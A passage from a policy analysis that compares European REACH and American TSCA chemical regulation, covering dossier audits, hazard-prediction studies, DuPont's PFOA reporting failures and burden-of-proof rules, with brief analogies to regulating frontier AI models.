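A company can also fill a heading in the dossier without testing its own substance. It may claim a waiver if the rules make a test unnecessary. For example, it need not test how a substance reacts with water if the substance breaks down readily in the environment or hardly dissolves. Or it may use "read-across", which means submitting test results for a similar substance and explaining why they should apply, for instance because the two share a reactive part or break down into similar products. Companies can also combine several weaker pieces of evidence or use computer predictions. REACH encourages these substitutes because it treats new tests on vertebrates as a last resort.

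European dossiers also contain many predictions based on similar molecules. The company has to make these predictions and put its reasoning in the file, where others can check it. In the United States, EPA officials had to make them, usually because the company had sent no data.

### The German audits

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) carried out the largest independent checks of these dossiers for the German Environment Agency. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) evaluated 1,814 of an initial 1,932 dossiers on substances made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. It examined eight items, including genetic damage, effects of repeated doses, reproduction, toxicity to wildlife and exposure of the environment. A reviewer answered a fixed series of questions about each item and marked it as compliant, non-compliant or, if the screening could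 not settle it, complex. A dossier was non-compliant if any item was non-compliant.

By this standard 58% of the dossiers were non-compliant and 42% remained undecided. Exactly one dossier passed on every item.

These figures overstate how incomplete the dossiers were. Most of the failing dossiers fell short on one or two items, and the German Environment Agency put the share that failed on two or more at 27% of all dossiers. When one fault fails the whole dossier, the failure rate can be high even if each item is usually in order. For example, if each of eight items had an independent 10% chance of failing, 57% of dossiers would fail. Springer and colleagues acknowledged that their rule was strict, but thought it justified for chemicals that companies produce in such large amounts.

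Two faults were especially common. Some studies tested a material that did not match the substance the company was registering, and the company gave no good reason for the difference. Others did not follow an accepted test method. Genetic damage was the item that failed most often, at 28%, mainly because companies had left out a required test without justification.

Most of the undecided cases involved waivers or data from similar substances, which the first screening was not designed to judge. Oertel and colleagues returned to the same 1,814 dossiers in 2017 to check those arguments, and Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, extended the work to substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Both reported results for each item instead of each dossier:

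| Audit | Tonnes a year | Dossiers | Result for | Failed | Met the requirements | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues, 2015 | 1,000 or more | 1,814 | Whole dossier | 58% | One dossier | 42% |
| Oertel and colleagues, 2017 | 1,000 or more | The same 1,814 | Each item | 12–61% | 19–56% | 12–61% |
| Oertel and colleagues, 2020 | 100 to 1,000 | 2,053 screened, 500 examined further | Each item | 9–46% (average 24%) | 14–57% (average 45%) | 11–76% (average 31%) |

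For the largest-volume substances, BfR reported an average failure rate of about a third across the eight items. This is lower than 58% only because it averages over items. On the worst item, 61% of dossiers failed, so at least 61% must have had some fault once the reviewers had looked at the waivers and substitutes.

The 2017 audit also checked whether the material tested in a sample of the most important studies matched the registered substance. It did in 66% of the studies and did not in 28%; the other 6% were unclear. Some of the mismatches may have been unlabelled attempts at read-across.

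An item could fail because it was poorly documented, even if the underlying science was sound. When a company used data from a similar substance, the 2017 reviewers checked that it had supplied a suitable study and the right kind of argument. They did not judge whether the argument was scientifically correct, which would have taken far longer. A dossier could therefore also pass with a comparison between two chemicals that behave differently.

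Some evidence supports the general finding. Springer and colleagues compared their human health results for 31 substances with ECHA's official decisions and found that the two largely agreed, although the German methods differed from ECHA's legal procedure. Cefic (2018), the European chemical industry's association, also accepted that both companies and authorities needed to work harder on dossier quality. The audits also needed few staff. *Results from the German REACH-Compliance Project* (Eisenträger, 2015) reports that the first one employed three people at BfR for a year.

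### The European agency's own checks

ECHA carries out the official compliance checks and must by law check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. If it finds a gap, it can issue a decision requiring the company to supply the missing information. In the ten years to 2018, ECHA checked 1,780 dossiers. Most failed on at least one item, and ECHA made 4,170 separate requests for information. It closed 1,442 evaluations, and in 1,235 of them (86%) the company ended up with compliant information, which suggests that companies could fill many of the gaps when required to.

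ECHA has since checked far more files. In one set of evaluations, it found important data missing from about three quarters of registrations, according to *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data* by Assent, a company that sells compliance services. The report describes a plan, made after that finding, to check about 30% of registered substances by 2027. In 2024, ECHA completed 313 checks covering almost 2,000 registrations, according to the National Law Review. The latest annual figures, from Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026), show that 214 checks on some 1,200 registrations for 196 substances led to 208 requests for more data. ECHA also assessed 241 replies to its requests, including some from earlier years. It found 70% sufficient and urged national authorities to take enforcement action over the rest.

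ECHA does not choose dossiers at random, so the fact that it made almost as many requests as checks does not show that nearly every dossier is deficient. CIRS's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*, a summary by a consultancy, explains that the agency concentrated on serious hazards and high-tonnage substances, where the requirements are hardest to meet. By the end of 2025 it had checked 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5% of all those submitted. Britain, which runs its own version of REACH, has checked far fewer. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, from the British health and safety regulator, records 13 completed checks, six of which led to draft decisions. The checks covered only substances that were not registered under the European system before 2021, because transitional arrangements still applied to the older ones.

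ECHA's latest five-year review found that the quality of dossiers had improved, according to the EU Chemicals Platform, a European Union website for the industry, but many substances were still waiting for a full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports that the agency still lists the availability and quality of data among the main problems, along with companies that are slow to update their registrations. Nearly two decades after REACH took effect, ECHA is still trying to get information that the law required before sale.

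### What the public could see

Before Congress amended TSCA in 2016, companies could withhold much of the information in the notices they filed with EPA from the public. EPA officials told GAO that about 95% of notices contained some information that the company claimed as confidential, though a claim might cover only a production figure. Companies frequently claimed the chemical's name as confidential, and EPA would then publish only a generic name, which didn't tell readers exactly what the chemical was.

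EPA could reject unjustified confidentiality claims, but each challenge took time and the agency made only about 14 a year. Companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged. EPA had picked claims it already suspected, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about the rest. However, a 1992 EPA study had also found extensive problems with inappropriate claims.

EPA also generally could not share confidential material with state agencies or foreign governments. When Illinois gained access for a study, its regulators found the toxicity data useful for planning responses to chemical accidents. They also found possible violations of state rules, including cases where companies had given information to EPA but not to the state. The restriction on sharing data abroad hindered international work on the models that EPA used to predict toxicity.

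REACH makes more information public. GAO noted in 2007 that REACH requires companies to disclose basic properties, such as melting and boiling points, and methods for detecting a dangerous substance in the environment. Companies generally cannot keep a substance's trade name or safe-use guidance secret. With wider disclosure, outside scientists can spot a weak study that an official has missed, but only if the published part of the file has enough detail.

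### Requiring a file and getting a good one

Europe's system produced far more safety information than the American one. The failure rates can hide this because researchers judged the two systems by different standards. The 1983 study counted any toxicity result in an American notice, however simple. A European dossier could fail for lacking a two-generation reproduction study and still contain more evidence than almost any premanufacture notice.

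Even so, every dossier that failed the German audits had passed ECHA's completeness check. The agency assessed data quality only in later compliance checks, which most dossiers never received. A company that expected no further questions had little reason to pay for a long study if a weakly argued waiver would get it a registration number. The first German screening is consistent with this explanation, since only 5% of dossiers clearly met the requirements on reproduction and 4% those on toxicity to wildlife, the two items that called for the most elaborate studies. Springer and colleagues also thought that some companies had misunderstood the requirements, which were complicated.

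A filing requirement therefore works much better if someone reads the filings and can send inadequate ones back. There are few enough frontier models that an AI authority could read every filing.

Audits of files cannot find products for which nobody filed anything. The EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) describes an inspection project in which one in three of the substances checked in imported mixtures lacked a REACH registration. An auditor also cannot tell from a file whether a company ran several studies and submitted only the most favourable one.

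A count of missing tests does not measure how many dangers went unnoticed, because some of those tests would have shown that the chemical was harmless. The Office of Technology Assessment recognised this in 1983 and outlined a different kind of study, in which scientists would re-examine individual chemicals and ask whether more data would have changed EPA's decision. Compliance also does not show that dangers were addressed, since a dossier containing an alarming test result is fully compliant even if the authority never acts on it.

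## Which chemical hazards each system found, and when

In 1993 EPA and the European Commission completed a study of new chemicals for which companies had already carried out the European base set of tests. The results give a rough measure of what American reviewers were missing without those tests, and of what the tests could not detect.

### The same chemicals, predicted and tested

The study covered 144 chemicals. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), the Commission sent EPA information like that in a typical premanufacture notice, and EPA's scientists used structure-activity analysis to predict each chemical's properties and hazards. The two sides then compared the predictions with the European test results. EPA (1994) published the findings as *U.S. EPA/EC Joint Project on the Evaluation of (Quantitative) Structure Activity Relationships*. For the main hazards, they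 were:

| Hazard | Chemicals compared | Agreement | EPA's prediction too low | EPA's prediction too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of a single swallowed dose | 142 | 85% | 20 | 1 |
| Skin irritation | 144 | 82% | 8 | 18 |
| Eye irritation | 144 | 78% | 13 | 18 |
| Skin allergy | 140 | 84% | 19 | 4 |
| Effects of repeated doses | 143 | 57% | 42 | 19 |
| Damage to genetic material (mutagenicity) | 142 | 87% | 6 | 14 |
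| Toxicity to fish | 130 | 82% | 9 | 14 |
| Toxicity to water fleas | 127 | 71% | 17 | 20 |

For fish and water fleas, EPA and the Commission generally counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the measured value.

The agreement rates overstate how well EPA identified hazardous chemicals, because most of the chemicals were fairly harmless. Of the 142 chemicals tested for toxicity when swallowed, European authorities had classified only 21 as harmful or toxic, and EPA rated 18 of those 21 as low in toxicity. EPA still agreed with the tests 85% of the time, but rating all 142 chemicals as low would have produced the same rate. Similarly, EPA identified only nine of the 28 chemicals that European authorities had classified as causing skin allergies.

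EPA predicted these short-term effects only for the study. Its reviewers ordinarily concentrated on harm from longer exposure, so the comparison for repeated doses is a fairer test of their work. Most of the European results came from studies that dosed animals for 28 days, and the scientists graded the results on five levels from low to high. They graded 30 chemicals moderate or above, and EPA had given 15 of those the lowest grade. Those 15 included six of the eight chemicals that European authorities had classified as dangerous after repeated exposure.

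EPA might not have let all 15 through, because its reviewers might have worried about another effect of the same chemical. When EPA combined all its health concerns into one grade per chemical, 78% of the grades matched those from the tests. For 11% of the chemicals (about 16 of the 144), EPA's overall grade was low although the tests supported at least some concern. This is probably the study's best estimate of how often the American screening would have missed a health hazard that the base set could detect, though some of the 16 may have been only slightly worse than "low".

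EPA later assured GAO that its models erred towards false alarms. The study's results for fish fit that claim, but its results for health suggest the opposite, since EPA's overall grade was too low for 19% of the chemicals and too high for only 4%.

### When the exposure estimate is wrong

Even a correct prediction of toxicity can lead to the wrong decision if officials misjudge how much of the chemical people will encounter. Exposure depends partly on physical properties, which EPA found hard to predict although they are cheap to measure. Its estimates of vapour pressure, which affects how much of a chemical gets into the air, were within a factor of ten of the measured value for 63% of the chemicals. Its estimates of boiling point were within 50 degrees Celsius of the measured value for only 15 of 30 chemicals.

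GAO describes a case in which such an error mattered. In 1990 a company notified EPA of a chemical generically named dialkyldialkoxysilane. EPA predicted that it could damage the liver and lungs, among other effects, but imposed no controls because it expected little exposure. In 1991 another manufacturer filed a notice for the same chemical, with test results showing a vapour pressure 100 times higher than EPA had predicted. This meant people could inhale considerably more of it. EPA then found an unreasonable risk and proposed rules on new uses.

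This was largely luck. The second notice received a full review only because the first company had not yet started production. An EPA official told GAO that this hardly ever happened and that the agency would not have identified the risk without the test data.

Companies also revised their exposure figures when they learned that EPA planned to regulate a chemical. One company described a new manufacturing process that would cut its releases into water tenfold, and EPA could then no longer support its original concern. Such a change may have made the chemical safer, but EPA officials believed that companies made some of the revisions to avoid regulation. Companies were also not bound by the estimates in their notices.

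### Hazards outside the base set

The European tests could also be wrong. EPA's assessments initially differed from the test results on whether 21 chemicals damaged genetic material. EPA argued that in 12 of these cases the companies might have used tests known to work poorly on that class of chemical, and so missed a real effect, but only further tests could have settled this. Counting those 12 in EPA's favour raises the agreement rate from 87% to about 94%, the figure in the agency's own conclusions.

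A larger gap was that the base set contained no specific test for some effects. EPA suspected at least one of these effects in 66 of the 144 chemicals. It thought that 46 might harm a developing fetus, 33 might cause cancer and 21 might damage the nervous system. A European company could have completed every required test without investigating any of these effects.

EPA's suspicions were predictions, and the study could not show how many were right. The existing tests gave some indirect evidence. They showed signs of nervous system damage from six chemicals, and EPA had predicted such damage for only two of them. Each method raised concerns that the other did not.

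EPA records that the Commission, in its part of the conclusions, called the number of chemicals with suspected effects the base set did not cover "a considerable source of disquiet". An upcoming amendment to the European directive already provided for a screening test for reproductive toxicity, and the Commission thought it should consider covering the other missing effects too.

### How much the errors mattered

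EPA concluded that its method was useful and effective for picking out chemicals that needed closer scrutiny. On that view, an error of one grade matters little, and in 23 of the 42 underestimates for repeated doses, the tests had put the chemical only one step above low. The Commission's officials also thought that EPA had mostly underestimated the severity of effects and had seldom missed an effect completely. This seems generous, because EPA had given 38 of the 42 chemicals its lowest grade, and screening is meant to decide which chemicals need no further attention.

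The Commission nevertheless decided to keep the tests for irritation, allergy and repeated doses. European law attached consequences to a chemical's formal classification, such as severe restrictions on the use of carcinogens at work. Officials therefore needed to know which side of a numerical threshold a chemical fell on, and they could not determine that from a prediction of "low to medium". Twelve national authorities also had to reach consistent answers, whereas EPA could rely on a single group of experts who had worked together for many years.

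Despite these problems, the Commission suggested that predictions could be used to place a chemical in a danger category, but never to keep it out of one. Companies would then have gained nothing by submitting optimistic predictions. EPA thought that selected tests might be cheaper than a standard list. It recommended considering a repeated-dose test when it expected moderate or high exposure, and a mutagenicity test when it also had no data on similar molecules.

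The sample was not random, because companies had to give permission to use their data. EPA lists 3M and DuPont among those that agreed. The sample had more pesticides and medicines and fewer polymers than EPA usually reviewed, so the agency's scientists were partly working outside their normal experience. EPA explains that they also made predictions for pure substances, while European companies had generally tested the product as sold, with its impurities. These differences probably made the predictions look somewhat less accurate than they were in everyday use. The study also covered only EPA's first screening. A full review might have corrected some of the errors, but a chemical that the screening had wrongly passed would not normally have received one.

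### The duty to report a substantial risk

Companies often learn about a hazard after their product is on sale. Section 8(e) of TSCA requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell EPA immediately about new information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk. The duty applies to old chemicals as well as new ones. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that Congress was responding to manufacturers that had not promptly disclosed dangers, and gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

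A company may have to report a hazard before it has proof. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) sets out how to weigh the seriousness of an effect against its likelihood. The more serious the effect, the less exposure matters. If an animal study finds a significant increase in tumours or birth defects, the company should consider reporting it at once, even if the chemical is still in the laboratory and the company believes nobody is exposed to it.

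EPA had found in recent enforcement cases that some companies weighed a study with adverse results against other evidence, decided that the overall risk was low and reported nothing. These companies were judging the risk themselves, although Congress had created the duty to report so that EPA could judge it.

Some companies also complained that large penalties discouraged them from searching their old files, where they might find studies they should have reported years earlier. Each of those studies would be a violation. This is a variant of the incentive to avoid testing, except that here the company already had the results.

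In February 1991 EPA responded with the Compliance Audit Program, which set fixed penalties for late reports. A company that registered by 2 May agreed to search its files, submit every reportable study, and pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA would not pursue it further for reporting those studies late. Each of these penalties was less than the ordinary maximum at the time, $25,000 for each day of violation. A company with more than about 167 animal studies would reach the cap and could submit the rest without further penalty.

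The programme still relied on the company to decide what was reportable. EPA kept the right to impose its usual penalties if it later learned that a participant had withheld a reportable study. In revised terms, EPA (1991) urged companies to submit studies as they found them, and warned that it would look unfavourably on requests for more time from any company that had submitted nothing by late November.

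A later case suggests why such a bargain can work. After a 1998 complaint, Hewlett-Packard agreed to audit its facilities under a settlement that capped its total liability for the audit at $600,000. The company then submitted nine substantial-risk reports, which the threat of larger penalties had not led it to submit earlier. EPA says in *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* that each report would have been a million-dollar case without the cap.

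The alumni association says EPA has received more than 20,000 substantial-risk reports since 1977. One chemical can be the subject of many reports, and a report need not prove that a risk exists, so this figure is not a count of dangerous chemicals. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that follows chemical regulation, describes a backlog of about 3,000 reports at EPA. When staff finally worked through it, they flagged 920 reports as being of high interest and sent them to colleagues across the agency who could use the information but had not yet received it.

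### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical, in connection with its Teflon products at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, from 1951. Because PFOA was in use long before TSCA, it did not go through premanufacture review, and EPA relied heavily on what companies told it. The following dates come from *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), a memorandum by EPA's head of enforcement, and include allegations that DuPont settled before a judge ruled on them.

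- 1981: DuPont studies PFOA in pregnant workers and their children and obtains the first direct human evidence that it passes from mother to fetus. It does not report this to EPA.
- 1987: DuPont understands that tap water in homes near the plant contains more PFOA than its own guideline of one part per billion allows. It confirms this in 1988 and 1991 but does not report it.
- 1996: DuPont reaches a settlement under the Compliance Audit Program. EPA still does not have the 1981 results.
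- May 1997: EPA asks DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's waste permit. DuPont replies in June and leaves out the 1981 results.
- March 2001: Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action against DuPont over contaminated drinking water, sends EPA documents that he obtained through the case. They reveal both the 1981 study and the water tests.
- July 2004: EPA files its first complaint against DuPont.
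- September 2004: Bilott sends EPA blood test results for 12 people living near the plant. Their levels range from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with an American average of about 5.
- December 2004 and January 2005: DuPont gives EPA blood test results from 2002 for ten other residents, along with 41 boxes of documents. EPA already has most of the material, but it finds three unreported studies from 1997 in which rats inhaled related chemicals.
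- December 2005: EPA and DuPont agree on a penalty of $10.25 million, and DuPont undertakes to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects.

DuPont argued that it had already submitted similar results from laboratory animals, and that the 1981 data only confirmed them and did not establish a substantial risk. EPA considered the data highly significant because it had never had evidence from humans. As in the disagreement behind the audit programme, the company thought a result added little to what was already known, and the agency wanted to see it anyway.

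In this case a company found the hazard and an outsider made it public. The regulator did neither, even though it had a reporting law and had asked DuPont directly what the company knew. Bilott succeeded because a lawsuit gave him access to the company's internal documents. Such a lawsuit requires somebody to suspect harm already, so it is unlikely to reveal a danger before people are exposed.

The penalty was small compared with what the law allowed, which was up to $183.8 million for nearly twenty years of failing to report the 1981 study alone. EPA feared that a judge would divide this maximum by 30 if the missing data had not directly disrupted its work, or would count only the last five years. The Compliance Audit Program also weakened the case about tap water. EPA had issued so many notices, amendments and waivers for the programme between 1991 and 1996 that the judge could not tell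 whether EPA had given up the right to penalise companies for failing to report contamination. EPA agreed to count only the years from 1992 to 1996 for the tap water charge.

### From a European dossier to a protective measure

Under REACH, a company has to look for certain hazards even if nobody suspects them, which might have revealed the effects of a chemical like PFOA much earlier. But some of the most informative studies come late in the process. *Experiences of the REACH Testing Proposals System to Reduce Animal Testing*, by Taylor, Stengel and colleagues (2014), explains that companies must propose certain animal tests to ECHA before running them. Others can then submit scientific information that might make the test unnecessary, which ECHA has to consider. A European coalition against animal experiments commented on nearly half of 817 proposals.

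ECHA has to consider the comments and decide whether to allow the test before the company can run it. If the result is bad, officials still have to use a separate procedure, such as restriction or authorisation, before the law limits the chemical, which can be on sale during all of these steps.

The delay can be much longer if the company wrongly claims that it does not need a study. The error may go unnoticed until ECHA checks the dossier, if it ever does. A company that registered a substance at the first deadline in 2010 could have sold it for 15 years before ECHA found in 2025 that the study was missing and the search for the hazard began.

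It is hard to say how many hazards registration itself has uncovered. The European list of substances of very high concern is a poor measure because authorities can add a substance based on studies older than REACH. A fair count would include only hazards first found in tests that REACH required. It would also have to allow for companies that quietly dropped a chemical after a bad test result, since these cases would be successes for the law but would rarely appear on any official list.

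### Estimating what everyone missed

Official counts of hazards are difficult to compare because they depend on how hard people looked and how easily they could act. According to GAO, EPA issued rules to control only four new chemicals and five existing ones in the almost 18 years to 1994. This could mean that few chemicals were dangerous, that reviewers failed to recognise the dangers, or that they recognised them but could not meet the legal standard for a rule. GAO mainly blamed the legal standard. A rise in substantial-risk reports is just as ambiguous, since companies may be finding more hazards or reporting more of those they find.

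Critics of the American system often start from harm that has already come to light. *Not That Innocent*, by the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, points out that industrial chemicals are widespread in people's bodies and that there is growing evidence some of them cause harm. Such cases prove that the system missed some hazards, but they cannot show how often, because nobody knows how many other chemicals would fail a thorough test.

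The joint study avoids this problem for the hazards in the base set, because companies had tested nearly all the chemicals for them whether or not anyone was worried. It does not avoid it for cancer or birth defects. To measure how often each system missed those, researchers would have to randomly sample the chemicals it had allowed onto the market and run the long studies that most had never had. This would take years and many animals. An AI authority could do something similar with far fewer resources by choosing released models at random and testing them much more thoroughly than their developers had.

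## How statutes and courts assigned the burden of proof

GAO mainly blamed the legal standard for how few chemicals EPA had controlled by rule. But TSCA set different standards for ordering tests, restricting a new chemical and banning an existing one. Congress and the courts have since changed how those standards work.

### The testing catch

Under the original law, EPA could make a company test a chemical only by issuing a formal rule. GAO explains that the agency first had to show that existing data were insufficient. It then had to show either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make it in substantial quantities with substantial exposure of people or the environment.

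The first option was nearly circular. If officials suspected that an unstudied solvent damaged the liver, they needed some evidence of the damage before they could order a study to look for it. A company that had done no research had little evidence to give them, so it benefited from its ignorance, as Wagner described.

Under the second option, EPA could require tests of a chemical without suspecting that it was harmful, if companies made a lot of it and people came into contact with it. An AI law could similarly require tests of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. But this option did not cover potent chemicals made in small amounts, and EPA still had to write and defend a rule each time. It issued only 130 testing rules in more than 30 years, according to Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*. Both work at Bergeson & Campbell, which advises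 chemical companies.

The standard for new chemicals was easier to meet. EPA could restrict a new chemical if it lacked enough information to evaluate it and the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or would involve substantial production and exposure. EPA did not have to prove harm, but it had to act before the notice period ended.

Freedhoff (2026), in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*, explained to a Senate committee why most new chemicals went on sale without a formal risk assessment. She had helped negotiate the 2016 amendment as a congressional aide and later ran EPA's chemicals office. She said that officials had sometimes taken a quick look and felt confident, and that at other times the 90-day review period ran out while they still did not know enough to be sure. She gives no figures for how often each happened.

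### The asbestos ban

Banning a chemical already in use was much harder. EPA needed a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical presented an unreasonable risk, and it had to weigh the harm against the chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the economic effects of the rule. It then had to choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection.

In July 1989 EPA used this power to ban nearly all products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre known to cause the cancer mesothelioma. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of the ban. According to Bergeson and Engler, the court found that EPA had not adequately considered milder measures. It also held that EPA had to evaluate how toxic the substitutes were. The ban survived only for uses that were not ongoing at the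 time.

EPA had plenty of evidence that asbestos was dangerous, but it lost because it also had to prove claims about the alternatives, each of which needed its own evidence. If nobody had tested a substitute, EPA could again need evidence of risk before it could order tests. An AI law that required the least burdensome measure would create a similar problem, because officials would have to show that monitoring or limits on access would not be enough before they could stop a release.

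According to Bergeson and Engler, the decision effectively ended EPA's efforts to ban existing chemicals, and the agency looked for narrower restrictions instead. But the ruling cannot fully explain why EPA regulated so few existing chemicals. The agency had issued rules on only five by 1994, and most of the years covered by that count were before the ruling.

Congress dropped the least-burdensome requirement in 2016, but EPA must still support its rules with substantial evidence. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, along with the risk finding behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court found EPA's analysis arbitrary, lacking substantial evidence and inconsistent with the duty to use the best available science. A change of government may have contributed to the ruling. *Judges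 Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that during oral argument the judges questioned policies EPA had chosen not to defend.

A court can also require an agency to support a decision not to regulate with evidence. In May 2026 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, sent back EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving out some routes of exposure, such as wastewater. Duvall, Carra and colleagues (2026) explain in *TSCA Mid-Year Update* that a section of TSCA requires EPA to restrict toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things. The court held that EPA could not use low exposure to justify doing nothing about a chemical covered by that section.

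### Which burdens REACH reversed

REACH makes companies produce most of the evidence, but they have to prove their case only in authorisation. Descriptions of REACH as reversing the burden of proof often miss this difference. Bergeson and Engler, for example, contrast a company's duty under REACH to produce data supporting a chemical's safety with EPA's old duty to prove that an existing chemical was dangerous.

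The "no data, no market" rule for registration requires a company to produce evidence. From 10 tonnes a year, the evidence must include a chemical safety report, the company's own assessment of the risks. But the company does not have to persuade an official that the chemical is safe.

The applicant bears the burden of proof in authorisation, but the authorities have to act first. ECHA or a national authority must prepare a dossier showing that a substance meets the criteria for very high concern, for instance because it causes cancer, and the European Commission must then make the substance subject to authorisation.

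Restriction leaves the burden of proof with the authorities. ECHA or a national authority has to show that a substance poses a risk that companies do not adequately control and that needs action across the European Union. Companies can keep selling the substance until the restriction takes effect.

| Procedure | Who supplies the evidence | Who must prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
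| TSCA, new chemical, before 2016 | The company, but only what it has | EPA: possible unreasonable risk, or substantial production and exposure | EPA may restrict it, but production can start if EPA does nothing |
| TSCA, new chemical, since 2016 | The company, but only what it has | EPA must make a finding either way | EPA must restrict it |
| TSCA, ban on an existing chemical, before 2016 | Mostly EPA | EPA: unreasonable risk, and no milder measure is adequate | It stays on sale |
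| REACH registration | The company, including required tests | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | The company can sell it once the file is complete |
| REACH authorisation | The authorities for listing, then the company | The company: adequate control, or benefits that outweigh the risk and no alternative | The company may not use it |
| REACH restriction | The authorities, with help from company files | The authorities: unacceptable risk | It stays on sale |

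Registration makes it easier for authorities to meet their burden of proof when they seek a restriction, because companies have already had to file data. GAO notes that regulators can also require more tests when they need them to evaluate a risk. A law can therefore help an authority prove danger without making companies prove safety. A registration scheme with compulsory tests would do this for AI.

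### The 2016 amendment as a natural experiment

The 2016 amendment to TSCA is the closest thing to a natural experiment on these rules. The same agency kept receiving the same kind of notice, and companies had no new duty to test before filing, but the agency now had to make a finding before production could start.

JD Supra's *TSCA Reform* explains that Congress also let EPA restrict a new chemical merely because the agency lacks information about it. EPA had previously needed both insufficient information and a possible risk or substantial exposure, but Congress replaced the "and" with "or". If EPA finds that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start manufacturing it at once.

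Few people seem to have expected a large change. Freedhoff recalls EPA telling Congress that the new provisions would only codify its existing practice, and says that some staff were shocked when they read the final law. Bergeson and Engler say that most in the industry thought the old review of new chemicals worked well. Congress was not responding to a sudden crisis in the programme, which makes the comparison somewhat more useful.

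The main figures, from Freedhoff for risk assessments and from Bergeson and Engler for the rest, are:

| | Before 2016 | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemicals with a formal risk assessment | About 20% | All, by law |
| Decisions on premanufacture notices | More than 700 a year | 185 a year on average, 2017–2024 |
| New chemicals with some restriction | About 24% | 85% |
| Time for review | Normally 90 days, after which the company could start | More than 500 days on average |

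Bergeson and Engler give the new average review time as 512 days in one place and 502 in another. The law allows EPA no more than 180 days, even with an extension. According to Duvall and colleagues, EPA's backlog, which includes some filings other than premanufacture notices, fell from 584 submissions in January to 571 on 1 June 2026.

The number of decisions fell partly because what a decision involves changed. Before 2016, many decisions were quick judgements that a chemical needed no further attention.

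The number of chemicals that EPA restricted each year seems to have changed little, even though the percentage rose sharply. Before the amendment, 24% of about 700 decisions a year was about 170 chemicals. Afterward, 85% of 185 was about 160. The number that EPA cleared without restrictions fell much more, from about 530 a year to fewer than 30. These are rough calculations from averages, and the mix of chemicals may have changed as companies filed fewer notices. But they suggest that the amendment mainly stopped chemicals from passing with little scrutiny, rather than increasing the number that EPA restricted.

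Some of those 530 were probably hazardous, since EPA's screening had missed some health hazards in the joint study with the European Commission. Nobody has published a similar comparison for reviews after 2016, so there is no direct measure of how many more hazards the new reviews find.

The 85% figure does not fill this gap, because EPA may have imposed some restrictions as a precaution when it lacked information. Bergeson and Engler complain that EPA restricts every new chemical except those it considers low in hazard, whatever data the company provides. Engler told a Senate committee that the restricted chemicals include biodegradable substances that qualify for EPA's own list of safer ingredients, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). Duvall and colleagues count only 13 findings in the first half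 of 2026 that a chemical or microorganism was not likely to present an unreasonable risk. Every other completed review found a possible risk, which requires EPA to issue an order.

Congress also tried to make it easier for EPA to require tests. Since 2016 the agency has been able to do so by order, without writing a rule, and it need not first find a possible risk if it needs the data to review a notice or evaluate an existing chemical. EPA has used this power slowly. In January 2021, more than four years after the amendment, it announced orders for nine existing chemicals, and in March 2022 it ordered more tests on eight of them. It planned 24 orders for PFAS, the chemical family that includes PFOA, but had issued only three by August 2023. Companies challenged several orders in court and, according to Bergeson and Engler, largely won the PFAS cases.

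Some of the litigation arises because a company has 60 days to challenge an order, but the real disagreement, such as whether an existing study is sufficient, may not emerge until much later. Companies therefore sue early to protect their right to object. EPA has not issued a test order under this section since October 2024, according to Duvall and colleagues.

### What else slowed EPA down

The required finding is only one possible reason for the delays. Congress gave EPA much more work on existing chemicals at the same time. By the end of June 2026, the agency had completed only one of the eleven risk evaluations that a court-approved settlement required it to finish that year.

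EPA also lacked staff and money. Freedhoff told Congress early in the Biden administration that the new chemicals programme had about half the resources it needed, and said in 2026 that this was still largely true. By then, the part of EPA that administers TSCA had lost about 40 of its roughly 360 staff in a year, and half of the 16 division directors in the wider chemicals and pesticides office had left their posts. In its 2027 budget request, EPA proposed cutting the equivalent of another 61 full-time jobs from TSCA work.

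Bergeson and Engler put more weight on the law's vague wording. For instance, EPA must consider "reasonably foreseen" uses of a chemical, which could mean almost any use an assessor can imagine. Four administrations have applied such terms differently. Bergeson and Engler also cite a January 2025 GAO report, which found that the new chemicals division did not follow most key practices for managing and assessing its results.

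These explanations may all be partly right, and comparing one agency before and after one law cannot separate their effects. The figures do not show how long reviews would take if EPA had enough staff, or whether a duty to make findings would have caused such delays if the definitions had been clearer.

### When the agency falls behind

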